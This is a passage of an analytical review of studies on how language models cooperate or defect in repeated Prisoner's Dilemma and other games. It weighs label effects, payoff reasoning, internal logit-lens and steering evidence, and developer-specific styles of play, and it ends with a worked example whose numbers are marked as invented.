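The three larger models cooperated on nearly every move until the last step, even when the prompt told them that defection was the equilibrium. When the moves were called Circle and Square, their cooperation rates fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. A model that had worked out from the payoffs that cooperation was worthwhile would have had no reason to cooperate less because the moves had different names.

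Llama 8B reacted differently to the wording. It almost always defected in the named game, but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs appeared without the name, with large differences between runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defected because it recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma, not because it compared the payoffs. That is plausible, since textbooks give defection as the answer to that game. The word "Cooperate" can't explain the increase in cooperation, because it was in the named version too, and the model still chose the shape that stood for cooperation 72 per cent of the time after the word was removed. But the unnamed prompt also described the task as "repeated", unlike the named one, and repetition is a sensible reason to cooperate more.

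The fall at the last step is also less consistent than the table suggests. The percentages for the altered prompts come from three to five runs each, in which the model's answers were sampled according to their probabilities. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also ran each version once with the model always giving its most probable answer. In that run Qwen 72B chose the cooperative shape in all 50 rounds, while Llama 70B did so in 74 per cent and Qwen 32B in 8 per cent. Qwen 72B's choices became less certain without the familiar words, but it could still cooperate consistently.

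A model that cooperates about 50 per cent of the time could also be following a rule rather than choosing at random. Two copies of tit-for-tat that occasionally make mistakes will cooperate about half the time over a long match, because each mistake starts a run of retaliation that lasts until the next one. The new labels may have made the models make mistakes more often without changing the rule they were following.

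Models could also favor either Circle or Square as a label. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports extra probability on actions labelled A, even when the order of the options changed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) guards against this bias by drawing a random pair of letters for each trial and shuffling the order of the options in every round. Randomizing the labels and their order in the Circle and Square version would separate the effect of removing the original words from the effect of the new ones.

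### Forty-eight unfamiliar games

Because so much has been written about the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs and moves labelled Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Of the rest, 18 had a move that was always best for at least one player, 12 had two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and 12 had only one equilibrium, in which both players randomise.

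They report that no model locked into cooperation on any of the six dilemmas when it drew its answers at random. This is true of the three larger models. Qwen 72B cooperated on at most 1 per cent of its moves in each dilemma, Qwen 32B on 4 to 11 per cent and Llama 70B on 7 to 39 per cent. But Llama 8B cooperated 95 per cent of the time on one dilemma, so it was effectively locked into cooperation there.

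These rates describe only one of the two copies, and the other sometimes cooperated more. The paper's main measure, Nash distance, makes it possible to work out how much. It compares how often each player used each move with the nearest equilibrium of a single round. If the two players in a dilemma cooperate on fractions a and b of their moves, the distance is

√(2a² + 2b²),

which is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. In the dilemma where one copy of Llama 70B cooperated 39 per cent of the time, the distance was 1.12, so the other copy must have cooperated about 69 per cent of the time. Together they cooperated on slightly more than half of their moves, much as the model had in the Circle and Square version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

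The random dilemmas also differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma in their payoffs, so they can't isolate the effect of words. In that same dilemma, mutual defection gives the two players 5 and 6 points and mutual cooperation gives them 6 and 7, a gain of one point each per round, compared with two in the standard game. A model that responded only to payoffs might reasonably cooperate less. Changing the labels within the Prisoner's Dilemma provides cleaner evidence.

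The random games are a better test of whether the models could work out an unfamiliar game. Play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42 per cent of the games for Qwen 72B, 17 per cent for Qwen 32B, 8 per cent for Llama 8B and none for Llama 70B. No model came close in the 12 games that require randomising. When Llama 8B always gave its most probable answer, the two copies playing each other repeated the same moves from the second round onwards in five of those 12 games. One copy then lost every remaining round, in one case by a total of 391 points. Switching moves would have stopped the losses, and the losing copy's prompt contained the payoffs and the full record of play.

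*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, which answered named textbook games perfectly. The researchers then gave it unnamed games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and counted a success if the best of four answers came close to equilibrium. The model succeeded in 34 per cent of games with two moves per player and 2 per cent of games with five. Always choosing the move with the best worst case succeeded in 72 and 28 per cent, respectively. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success in the smallest games from 34 to 10 per cent, which suggests it was imitating the examples rather than learning the method.

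The model could learn the calculation. After further training on solved games with two or three moves per player, it succeeded in every new two-move game and in 61 per cent of the larger five-move games. Some of its original failures may have been formatting errors, since it had to return only a strictly formatted list of probabilities for both players. Under the same rules, the larger Qwen3-32B gave a valid answer only 8 per cent of the time.

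Disguising a game doesn't always hurt a model's play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players claim numbers from a magic square and win with three that add up to 15. A harder version added 5 to every number, so the winning sum was no longer the familiar 15. Recent models made mistakes in all versions, but the disguise hardly changed their results, and their reasoning often identified the game as tic-tac-toe. Models that recognise the game from its rules may still use what they learned about tic-tac-toe in training.

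### Cooperation that depends on the partner

The larger models don't cooperate with every opponent, so the word Cooperate can't be all that matters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had all four models play one another in the named game, with one-word answers. Any two of the larger models cooperated for all 50 rounds. When one of them met Llama 8B, which defects, the average distance from mutual defection was between 0.07 and 0.09, which means the larger model made no more than about three cooperative moves in 50.

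Like the larger models, tit-for-tat cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, and two copies of it would cooperate in every round. They would earn 150 points each, while the copies of Llama 8B earned little more than 50. The models had no last round to reason back from, so the larger ones' strategy can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Their distance of 2.00 is the maximum only because the measure uses the equilibrium of a single round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this cooperation a failure to play Nash, but the prompt asked the models to maximise total points, and by that standard cooperation was the better result.

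The evidence that words matter is therefore the drop in cooperation when the labels changed, not the high cooperation rate before it. The words may have determined the models' first moves and how strongly they favored cooperation, while the partner's moves determined whether they continued to cooperate. Copying a partner can also be a learned habit, so these matches don't show that the models were calculating.

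### Reading a choice layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each word piece in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for every word piece it could write next. The scores determine how likely the model is to write each one.

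The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies that final conversion early, after each layer in turn. It gives a rough picture of what the model would write if it stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the scores for the two moves, z(C) and z(D), and calculated

P(Cooperate) = e^z(C) / (e^z(C) + e^z(D)).

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos averaged this reading over 50 prompts, each with an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected. In Llama 8B, which has 32 layers, the reading favoured Defect through the first 24. It then rose sharply to 95.2 per cent for Cooperate at the second-last layer and fell to 39.3 per cent at the last. They call the late rise a cooperative override and the drop a correction.

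Llama 70B showed the same rise, to 97.0 per cent, but fell only to 82.1 per cent in its last layers. Qwen 72B favoured Defect through the middle of the network, then jumped to 97.0 per cent in later layers and ended at 58.9 per cent. The paper does not report readings for Qwen 32B.

The late rise in Llama 8B depends on the words used as labels. It appeared in all four versions of the prompt that used Cooperate and Defect, but disappeared when the labels were Circle and Square. It was also absent from six of the random games. Llama 8B without instruction tuning had an even stronger rise, to about 99 per cent with no correction, though this was measured with an earlier version of the procedure. This result supports the view that the association comes from the original training text and not from later training to be agreeable.

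The early layers are harder to interpret. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe a model that favours the equilibrium move until the override pushes it away, which implies that the model had found that move. But early readings from a logit lens can be meaningless. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Furman and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and they developed a lens with an extra adjustment for each layer. In the random games, the shape of Llama 8B's curve depended on which label the prompt listed first and not on the payoffs, so its early preference for Defect may be just as superficial.

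### Changing the choice from inside

A reading can accompany a choice without causing it, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also intervened in Llama 8B. They had found a direction in the residual stream (a particular combination of its numbers) by subtracting the average activity on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. They first tried activation steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the stream while the model runs. This could raise or lower the reading, but large multiples made the model just repeat itself.

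Their more precise method, clamping, fixes the amount of that direction at one layer and at the last position in the prompt. If h is the list of numbers there and v is the direction, with length one, the new list is

h′ = h + (c − h·v)v.

The term h·v is the amount of the direction already present in h, and c is the amount the researchers want. The rest of h stays the same. As they raised c from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, the reading for Cooperate rose at every step, from 0 to 92.5 per cent, and the model still wrote fluently. This is good evidence that the direction affects the balance between the two words in Llama 8B.

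The clamping result is weaker evidence that the direction is the model's own mechanism for cooperating. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the three results agreed with one another but were almost at right angles to the original. Clamping the new directions at 30 gave readings of just 8, 51 and 21 per cent for Cooperate. Large interventions can also have unintended effects. Clamping at −30 along two of three random directions raised the reading from 39 per cent to 79 and 86 per cent. Only the original direction strongly controlled the reading both ways, and the researchers could not find it again with the same method.

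The "cooperative" direction also has a puzzling effect in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Adding more of the direction pushed Llama 8B towards the hare, whereas a direction that represented cooperation should favour the stag. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this as partial transfer, and it does show that the direction is not just a code for the word "Defect".

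Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a model with a direction for altruism and increased its generosity in several games. Even perfectly reliable steering would not show what normally activates such a direction. The direction could carry a fixed disposition, a reaction to a word or the result of careful reasoning, and steering would change the model's choice in each case. The evidence that words are the trigger comes instead from comparing prompts.

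### Do the internal readings predict how models play?

Llama 8B's readings did not track how often it cooperated. In the four versions with the familiar labels, its readings for Cooperate ended between 36 and 39 per cent, while its actual cooperation ranged from 2 to 100 per cent. This measurement did not detect what made the model start cooperating when the name was removed.

Llama 70B's readings also conflict with its play. After a history of mutual defection, its final reading was 82.1 per cent for Cooperate, yet it quickly defected against a partner that defected. The prompts may explain the difference. For the internal readings, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos left out the formatting that marks a user's message. They also used a prompt that asks the model to think step by step, but took the reading before it had written any reasoning. At that point, Llama 8B's most probable continuation began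 "Please respond with your answer" instead of naming a move. The readings therefore compare two words when the model was about to write something else. The clamping results share this limit because they use the same measurement.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do claim one match with behaviour. They write that the final readings put the three models in the same order as their play after a chain of thought, with Llama 8B near equilibrium, Qwen 72B partly cooperative and Llama 70B at "full cooperation". Their own results contradict this. These are the average distances in the named game, where 0 means constant defection and 2 means constant cooperation:

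| How the model answered | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After a chain of thought | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| After private reasoning | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

Llama 70B's distance after a chain of thought is 0.00, so both copies almost always defected. The paper correctly calls this near-Nash play in an earlier section, but the October 2026 version still contains the error. The model with the strongest internal lean towards Cooperate cooperated least after reasoning. The final readings fit the one-word answers better, since they are above 50 per cent for the two models that cooperated and below it for the one that defected. With only three models, that could easily be a coincidence.

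### What happens when models reason first

The same table contains the most serious problem for the view that models react to familiar words. The prompt included the words Cooperate and Defect in both conditions, but all three larger models always cooperated when they had to answer at once and mostly defected when they could write out their reasoning first. The words' strong effect on immediate answers was therefore much weaker after reasoning.

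However, the prompt for these matches stated that both players defect in equilibrium, so a model thinking step by step could have repeated that instead of working out the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that removing the hint made little difference, but they tested this, like the Circle and Square labels, only with one-word answers. Running all five versions with a chain of thought would show whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to the wording or gives it more text to react to. The results after private reasoning, which varied widely between runs, suggest that even a small change in the instruction to reason can matter.

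*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured how a small reasoning model's choice of move changed as it reasoned. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games against five kinds of programmed opponent. The prompt did not name the game, but the model still described its moves as cooperating and defecting. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers asked it to choose a move and measured the probability of each answer. In one round against a program that always cooperates, the model at first leaned towards cooperation. It switched to defection, the best response, soon after it had worked out that the opponent cooperated regardless of the model's own moves. Across all the games, the choice typically settled only 98 per cent of the way through the reasoning. Readings taken before the first sentence, like those from Llama and Qwen,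 could not have shown these later changes.

Newer models can also cooperate without the familiar words, as those that Tewolde and colleagues tested did in repeated games with neutral labels.

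## The case that training fixes a style of play

Even with neutral labels and identical payoffs, some language models cooperate on most of their moves and others on almost none. The third view is that each developer's training gives its models a standing tendency to cooperate or defect, which a new situation only partly changes.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the broadest case that training fixes a style of play. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 matches. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number, the total number of rounds and the full record of play. Random pairs of letters stood for the moves.

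### Twenty-five models compared

The cooperation rates combine results from ten games. Four are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, and three are public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a pot that everyone shares equally. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had the lowest rate, at 1.5 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 71.5 per cent. Anthropic's four larger models all had rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent.

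The models differed much less in other kinds of game. Affonso measured the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.06 for coordination games and 0.11 for games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons, while the 25 cooperation rates give about 0.5. Scores for reasoning ahead still ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso attributes the similarity to models learning similar game theory from similar text, and the differences in cooperation to each developer's later tuning.

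GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6 did not face the same opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, play one another as well as programmed strategies. The nine larger models played only the programmed strategies, once each per game. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its opponents do. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round before 72 per cent of its moves, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose overall cooperation rate was 32 points lower. After an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and Haiku 68.5 per cent. After a defection, they cooperated 4.5 and 5.1 per cent of the time. If both responded this way to opponents that cooperated half the time, Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 49 per cent of the time and Haiku about 37 per cent, a gap of only 12 points. GPT-5 Nano would stay near 2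 per cent, because it almost never cooperated even with a cooperative opponent.

The published rates suggest that the developer's identity predicts cooperation less strongly than Affonso claims in calling it the dominant predictor. Differences between developers account for about 40 per cent of the variance in cooperation rates among the 25 models, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Rates also vary widely within a single developer, from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent for OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent for Google's.

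Anthropic's models are the best example of a shared style. Affonso compared the words that models used to explain their moves and found that the Claude models resembled one another closely. OpenAI's models resembled other companies' models more than they resembled each other. Without Anthropic's models in the comparison, two models from the same developer were no more alike than two from different developers.

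### Changes between versions

Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. If training fixes a style of play, it does so for a particular version of a model, and the same company's next version may play very differently.

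The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated on 53.7 per cent of its moves, GPT-5.3 on 23.0 and GPT-5.4 on 48.4. At Google, cooperation fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Model size may explain part of the difference. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, reports that smaller models tend to defect more than larger ones in the same series. Affonso's longest OpenAI trend ends with GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model of its generation, which makes the decline look steeper. But size can't explain all of it, because the Mini models also fell by 44 points.

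Another possible cause is the way newer models reason. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often work out the payoffs of a single turn and then defect, even when this lowers their score over a longer game. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano reason before answering, unlike GPT-4o Mini and the GPT-4.1 models. But Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning, and found that it changed their cooperation rates by no more than two percentage points. Reasoning may therefore lead some models to defect, but not models in general.

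### What models do in the last round

In the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defection becomes the best move even against an opponent that reciprocates. The payoffs and labels stay the same, so a sudden drop in cooperation is good evidence that a model is responding to the change in its situation.

This test requires the model to know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had judged models by backward induction although no prompt mentioned the 15-round limit. Affonso's prompts did give the length. These are the percentages of cooperative moves:

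| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. The prediction of zero cooperation doesn't strictly apply to two of the ten games, a shared-resource game and one about visiting a crowded bar, because neither has a single move that is always best. But the Prisoner's Dilemma probably made up most of the larger models' matches, because each of its four versions had 13 programmed opponents and most other games had about three.

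Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its matches in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in all 61 matches in the tenth. This is the most profitable way to play against an opponent that reciprocates. Affonso compares it to a known equilibrium in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. However, the prompt labeled the last round as 10 of 10, so a model that only recalled the rule "defect in the last round" would have made the same moves. Gemini mentioned trust and reputation in its explanations through round nine and defection in round ten, but a model reciting the rule would probably use the same words.

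Under either explanation, Gemini identified the round in which the best move changed and played accordingly, without the word "Defect" as a cue. GPT-4.1 did almost the same, so this behaviour did not start with Gemini 3 and is not limited to Google's models.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, in a public goods game. The models cooperated more when told that the game had an indefinite length than when told it was finite, but they did not defect in a round they were told was the last. Teo concludes that they were recalling a response to a type of game rather than reasoning backward from its end.

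A drop in cooperation in the last round can also come from a simple timing rule. In the game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players try to bring a shared pool of money up to a target within ten rounds. Qwen3-235B seemed to skip its last payment because of the round number, regardless of how much was in the pool. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped paying when the pool had already reached its target, a sensible response to the state of the game.

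### Why Claude keeps cooperating

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of its last rounds, slightly more than in the round before. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that its explanations refer to fairness more than three times as often as Gemini 3 Pro's. But Affonso accepts that Claude may instead have failed to apply backward induction.

The 56.9 per cent figure makes Claude Opus 4.6's play look more random than it was. If the model responded to its opponents in the last round as it did in the rest of the game, about 59 per cent of them must have cooperated in round nine. It would then have cooperated with nearly all of those opponents and defected against nearly all the others. Tit-for-tat, which doesn't depend on the round number, would produce much the same play.

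It is also misleading to call Claude's failure a failure of backward induction. A player needs backward induction to decide what to do in round nine, but in round ten it only has to compare the payoffs. Pal and colleagues make this point about the older Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which cooperated in the last round of a game they knew would last ten rounds. When Pal and colleagues separately described a single round and stated that there would be no further interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials.

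This counts against both of Affonso's explanations in their simplest form. A model that valued cooperation for its own sake should have cooperated in a single round too, and a model that could not compare the payoffs should not have defected so consistently. Two possibilities remain for Claude Sonnet 4: it may cooperate in round ten because its partner has cooperated for nine rounds, or it may not infer from "lasts 10 rounds" and "this is round 10" that no rounds follow. Adding the statement about no further interaction to the round-ten prompt would help distinguish them. The answer might differ for Opus 4.6, which Pal and colleagues did not test, but Tewolde and colleagues also found that recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently defected in single-round dilemmas.

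GPT-5 Nano's constant defection comes closest to the strategy that full backward induction produces, but it also resembles a fixed habit. Against tit-for-tat, it scores less than half as much as cooperating until the last round would.

### Do five models respond to payoffs and length?

Pal and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal opponents by asking five models what they would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. In the prompts, they called the moves L and R, never named the game, and asked for a single letter as the answer.

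In one experiment, they changed the probability that the game would end after each round from 1 to 10, 20 and 50 per cent, with the usual payoffs. In another, they changed the cost of cooperating. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points each, and a player who cooperated with a defector received nothing. A lone defector received 10 + x and two defectors received x each. Using these payoffs in the earlier formulas gives the same condition for steady cooperation with grim trigger and with tit-for-tat:

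δ ≥ x / 10.

As x rises, the game must be expected to last longer for cooperation to be worthwhile. At x = 10, cooperation is never worthwhile, because two defectors earn as much as two cooperators and a lone defector earns twice as much.

The table shows how often each model opened with cooperation in these experiments, and how it played in games of known length, in per cent:

| Model | Opening, 1% → 50% chance of ending | Opening, x = 1 → x = 10 | Last of ten rounds | Single round |
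|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 → 20 | 92 → 28 | 100 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to both the length of the game and the cost. It opened with cooperation less often as the chance of the game ending rose, although the paper gives two figures for the 50 per cent condition (20 per cent in its table of raw counts and 46 per cent in its table of strategies). GPT-5 still opened with cooperation when the game was likely to be short. After exploiting a partner, however, it returned to cooperation in 86 per cent of trials when the chance of ending was 1 per cent, but in only 18 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

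The first three ending probabilities are a weak test because cooperating with a reciprocating partner is still the best response at each. At 50 per cent, δ equals the threshold for grim trigger and is below the one for tit-for-tat, so a model that keeps cooperating isn't necessarily making a mistake. The cost experiment is a clearer test. At x = 10, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation every time, although cooperating could no longer benefit them.

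Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest example of a fixed style. It defected after being exploited and cooperated otherwise, so how often it cooperated depended on its partner. It kept to this rule when the game's expected length or payoffs changed, for every ending probability and every cost below 10.

GPT-5's result also counts against the idea that a company's models share a style. It cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game of known length, whereas GPT-5 Nano, from the same company and generation, defected from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not defect in the last round, while Gemini 3 Pro always did in Affonso's games. These tests were small, with one game for each pairing of models. Pal and colleagues also chose settings that made most models' answers nearly the same each time, so fifty identical answers are little more evidence than a few would be.

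### A style that depends on the prompt

Some models played very differently in similar games, although a disposition should carry over from one experiment to another. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. In Affonso's games, it cooperated on only 19.9 per cent of its moves, and more often after an opponent defected than after one cooperated. Both studies used neutral labels and stated the number of rounds, but they differed in their opponents, in how much randomness they allowed in the answers and in whether models could explain their moves. Affonso's supplement also suggests that the letter for cooperation could change between rounds, which might have made it harder for a model to copy its partner's moves.

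A single sentence in the prompt can also override a model's usual style of play. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4 defected in every situation, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected in almost every one. The original prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points, so the new sentence did not change the best strategy. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated with a cooperative partner.

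Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) shows the same flexibility in programs that models wrote in advance. When GPT-5.4 Mini was told to write aggressive strategies, they cooperated with one another less than 1 per cent of the time. Its neutral strategies cooperated 88 per cent of the time, and its cooperative ones always did. A model's disposition is therefore best understood as what it does under a particular kind of prompt when nobody tells it how to behave.

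### Can a model have a style and still adapt?

A model can have a general tendency to cooperate or defect and still adapt its strategy. Two models may start from different levels of cooperation and both cooperate less when cooperating means giving up more. Gemini 3 Pro was less cooperative overall than Claude Opus 4.6, but it responded far more to the last round. A tendency that stays the same when the best move changes would be evidence against adaptation.

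*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models barely changed how often they cooperated, or cooperated more, when their partners were shuffled. Shuffling makes it harder to reward cooperation or punish defection, and people responded as those incentives suggest, cooperating on 56.1 per cent of moves with the same partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. The largest decrease among the models was a Gemma model's, from 93 to 88 per cent. A Qwen model cooperated every time in both conditions, and a Phi model's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

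### Which part of training leaves the disposition?

Affonso suggests that the differences come from how developers tune their models after the initial training on text. One possible cause is Anthropic's constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles to guide a model's training. But the models also differ in training text, size and use of reasoning, and comparing finished products can't separate these causes.

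Comparing the same model at successive stages of training gets closer to an answer. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, did this for seven series of open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each model after its initial training, after tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds, with a stated 99 per cent chance of another round and up to 40 past rounds visible. In the public goods game, the return on each contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.4 of its value. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total benefit to the others fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times the cost of cooperating. These are the average cooperation rates in per cent as the terms became worse:

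| Stage of training | Public goods game | Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 59.8 → 57.2 | 54.3 → 54.3 |
| After example answers | 43.2 → 33.7 | 15.9 → 13.4 |
| After preferences or rewards | 42.2 → 31.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |

Tuning greatly reduced cooperation, and most of the drop came by the end of training on example answers. The later training on preferences and rewards, which Affonso considers the likely source of cooperative style, added comparatively little in these small models. Tuning also made the models adapt more, because they responded more strongly to the payoffs in the public goods game.

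The untuned models may never have been disposed to cooperate. They cooperated about 54 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the payoffs, which is close to what random choices between two options would produce. Each model also played only copies of itself, so tuning changed its partners as well as its own choices, and some of the fall in cooperation could come from tuned models retaliating against each other. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of visible past rounds from two to forty, average cooperation fell by about 1 point for the untuned models, 8 points for models tuned on example answers and 11 points for models that had completed the final stage of tuning.

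Tuning can also make models more cooperative. In Teo's ten-round public goods game, the tuned Qwen 2.5 models contributed more than the untuned ones, both at the start and in the second half. Training can change how much a model cooperates, but the effect depends on the model and the game. To find out why Claude and GPT-5 Nano differ so much, researchers would need to compare their earlier training stages in the same way.

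## How to tell the three explanations apart

A single result rarely shows which of the three explanations is right. For example, all three can account for a model that cooperates with tit-for-tat in a long game. Their predictions differ only when researchers change something in the setup and check whether the model's play changes with it.

A surface change gives the game new names, a new story or new action labels and leaves the best move as it was. A structural change alters the payoffs, length, opponent or rules, so the best move may be different too. Each explanation predicts its own pattern of responses:

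| Change | Computes from payoffs | Led by familiar words | Fixed disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels replace Cooperate and Defect | No change | Large change | Little change |
| Each payoff x becomes 2x + 1 | No change | Little change, unless the usual numbers were a cue | Little change |
| Chance of ending rises from 10 to 75 per cent, against tit-for-tat | Switches to defection | Little change, unless the new wording is a cue | Little change |
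| A program that always defects replaces tit-for-tat | Soon defects | Little change | Same rule, but perhaps different moves |

Few models will match one column exactly. A model can weigh the payoffs and still lean towards the word "Cooperate", so researchers need to measure the size of each effect. The last row can mislead, because a model with a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat will also defect more against a program that always defects. Researchers can avoid this confusion by comparing opening moves, or moves that follow the same outcome in the previous round.

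### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model plays 100 matches against tit-for-tat in each of four conditions, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. To keep the sums short, suppose also that it either cooperates throughout a match or defects throughout. These invented figures are the percentages of matches in which it cooperates:

| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar labels | 90 | 70 |
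| Neutral labels | 80 | 20 |

The label effect is the difference between the rows. Familiar labels raise cooperation by 10 points at δ = 0.9 and by 50 points at δ = 0.25, or 30 on average. The structure effect is the difference between the columns. The longer game raises cooperation by 20 points with familiar labels and by 60 with neutral ones, or 40 on average. The interaction is the difference between those two structure effects, 60 − 20 = 40 points.

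A player who computed perfectly would cooperate in every match at δ = 0.9 and in none at δ = 0.25, whatever the labels. Its label effect and interaction would be zero, and its structure effect would be 100 points. The invented model does adapt, but the familiar words keep it cooperating in short games, where defecting scores higher. An experiment that used only familiar labels would have found a 20-point response to length, so the model would have seemed to barely adapt, while an experiment that used only neutral labels would have missed the effect of the familiar words. Part of the interaction could be a ceiling effect, though, because a model that already cooperates in 80 per cent of matches can rise by only 20 points.

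Cooperation rates don't say how much a mistake costs. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns an expected 30 points at δ = 0.9 and steady defection earns 14, so each match of the wrong kind loses 16 points. At δ = 0.25 defection is better, by 5.33 points to 4, and the wrong choice loses 1.33. Multiplying these losses by the share of matches the model gets wrong gives the points lost against the best response:

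| Condition | Points lost per match | Share of the best score | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar labels, δ = 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Neutral labels, δ = 0.9 | 3.2 | 10.7% | 0.8 |
| Familiar labels, δ = 0.25 | 0.93 | 17.5% | 0.3 |
| Neutral labels, δ = 0.25 | 0.27 | 5.0% | 0.8 |

The last column shows efficiency, on a scale from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) where 0 is the score of the worst possible response to an opponent and 1 is the score of the best. The model loses the most raw points in long games with neutral labels, but only because long matches have more points to lose. Its efficiency is lowest in short games with familiar labels, where it usually picks the wrong strategy. Efficiency is better for comparing games of different lengths, but raw points are still worth reporting because a model may have little reason to be careful when only 1.33 points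 are at stake.

### Why more change is not always more adaptation

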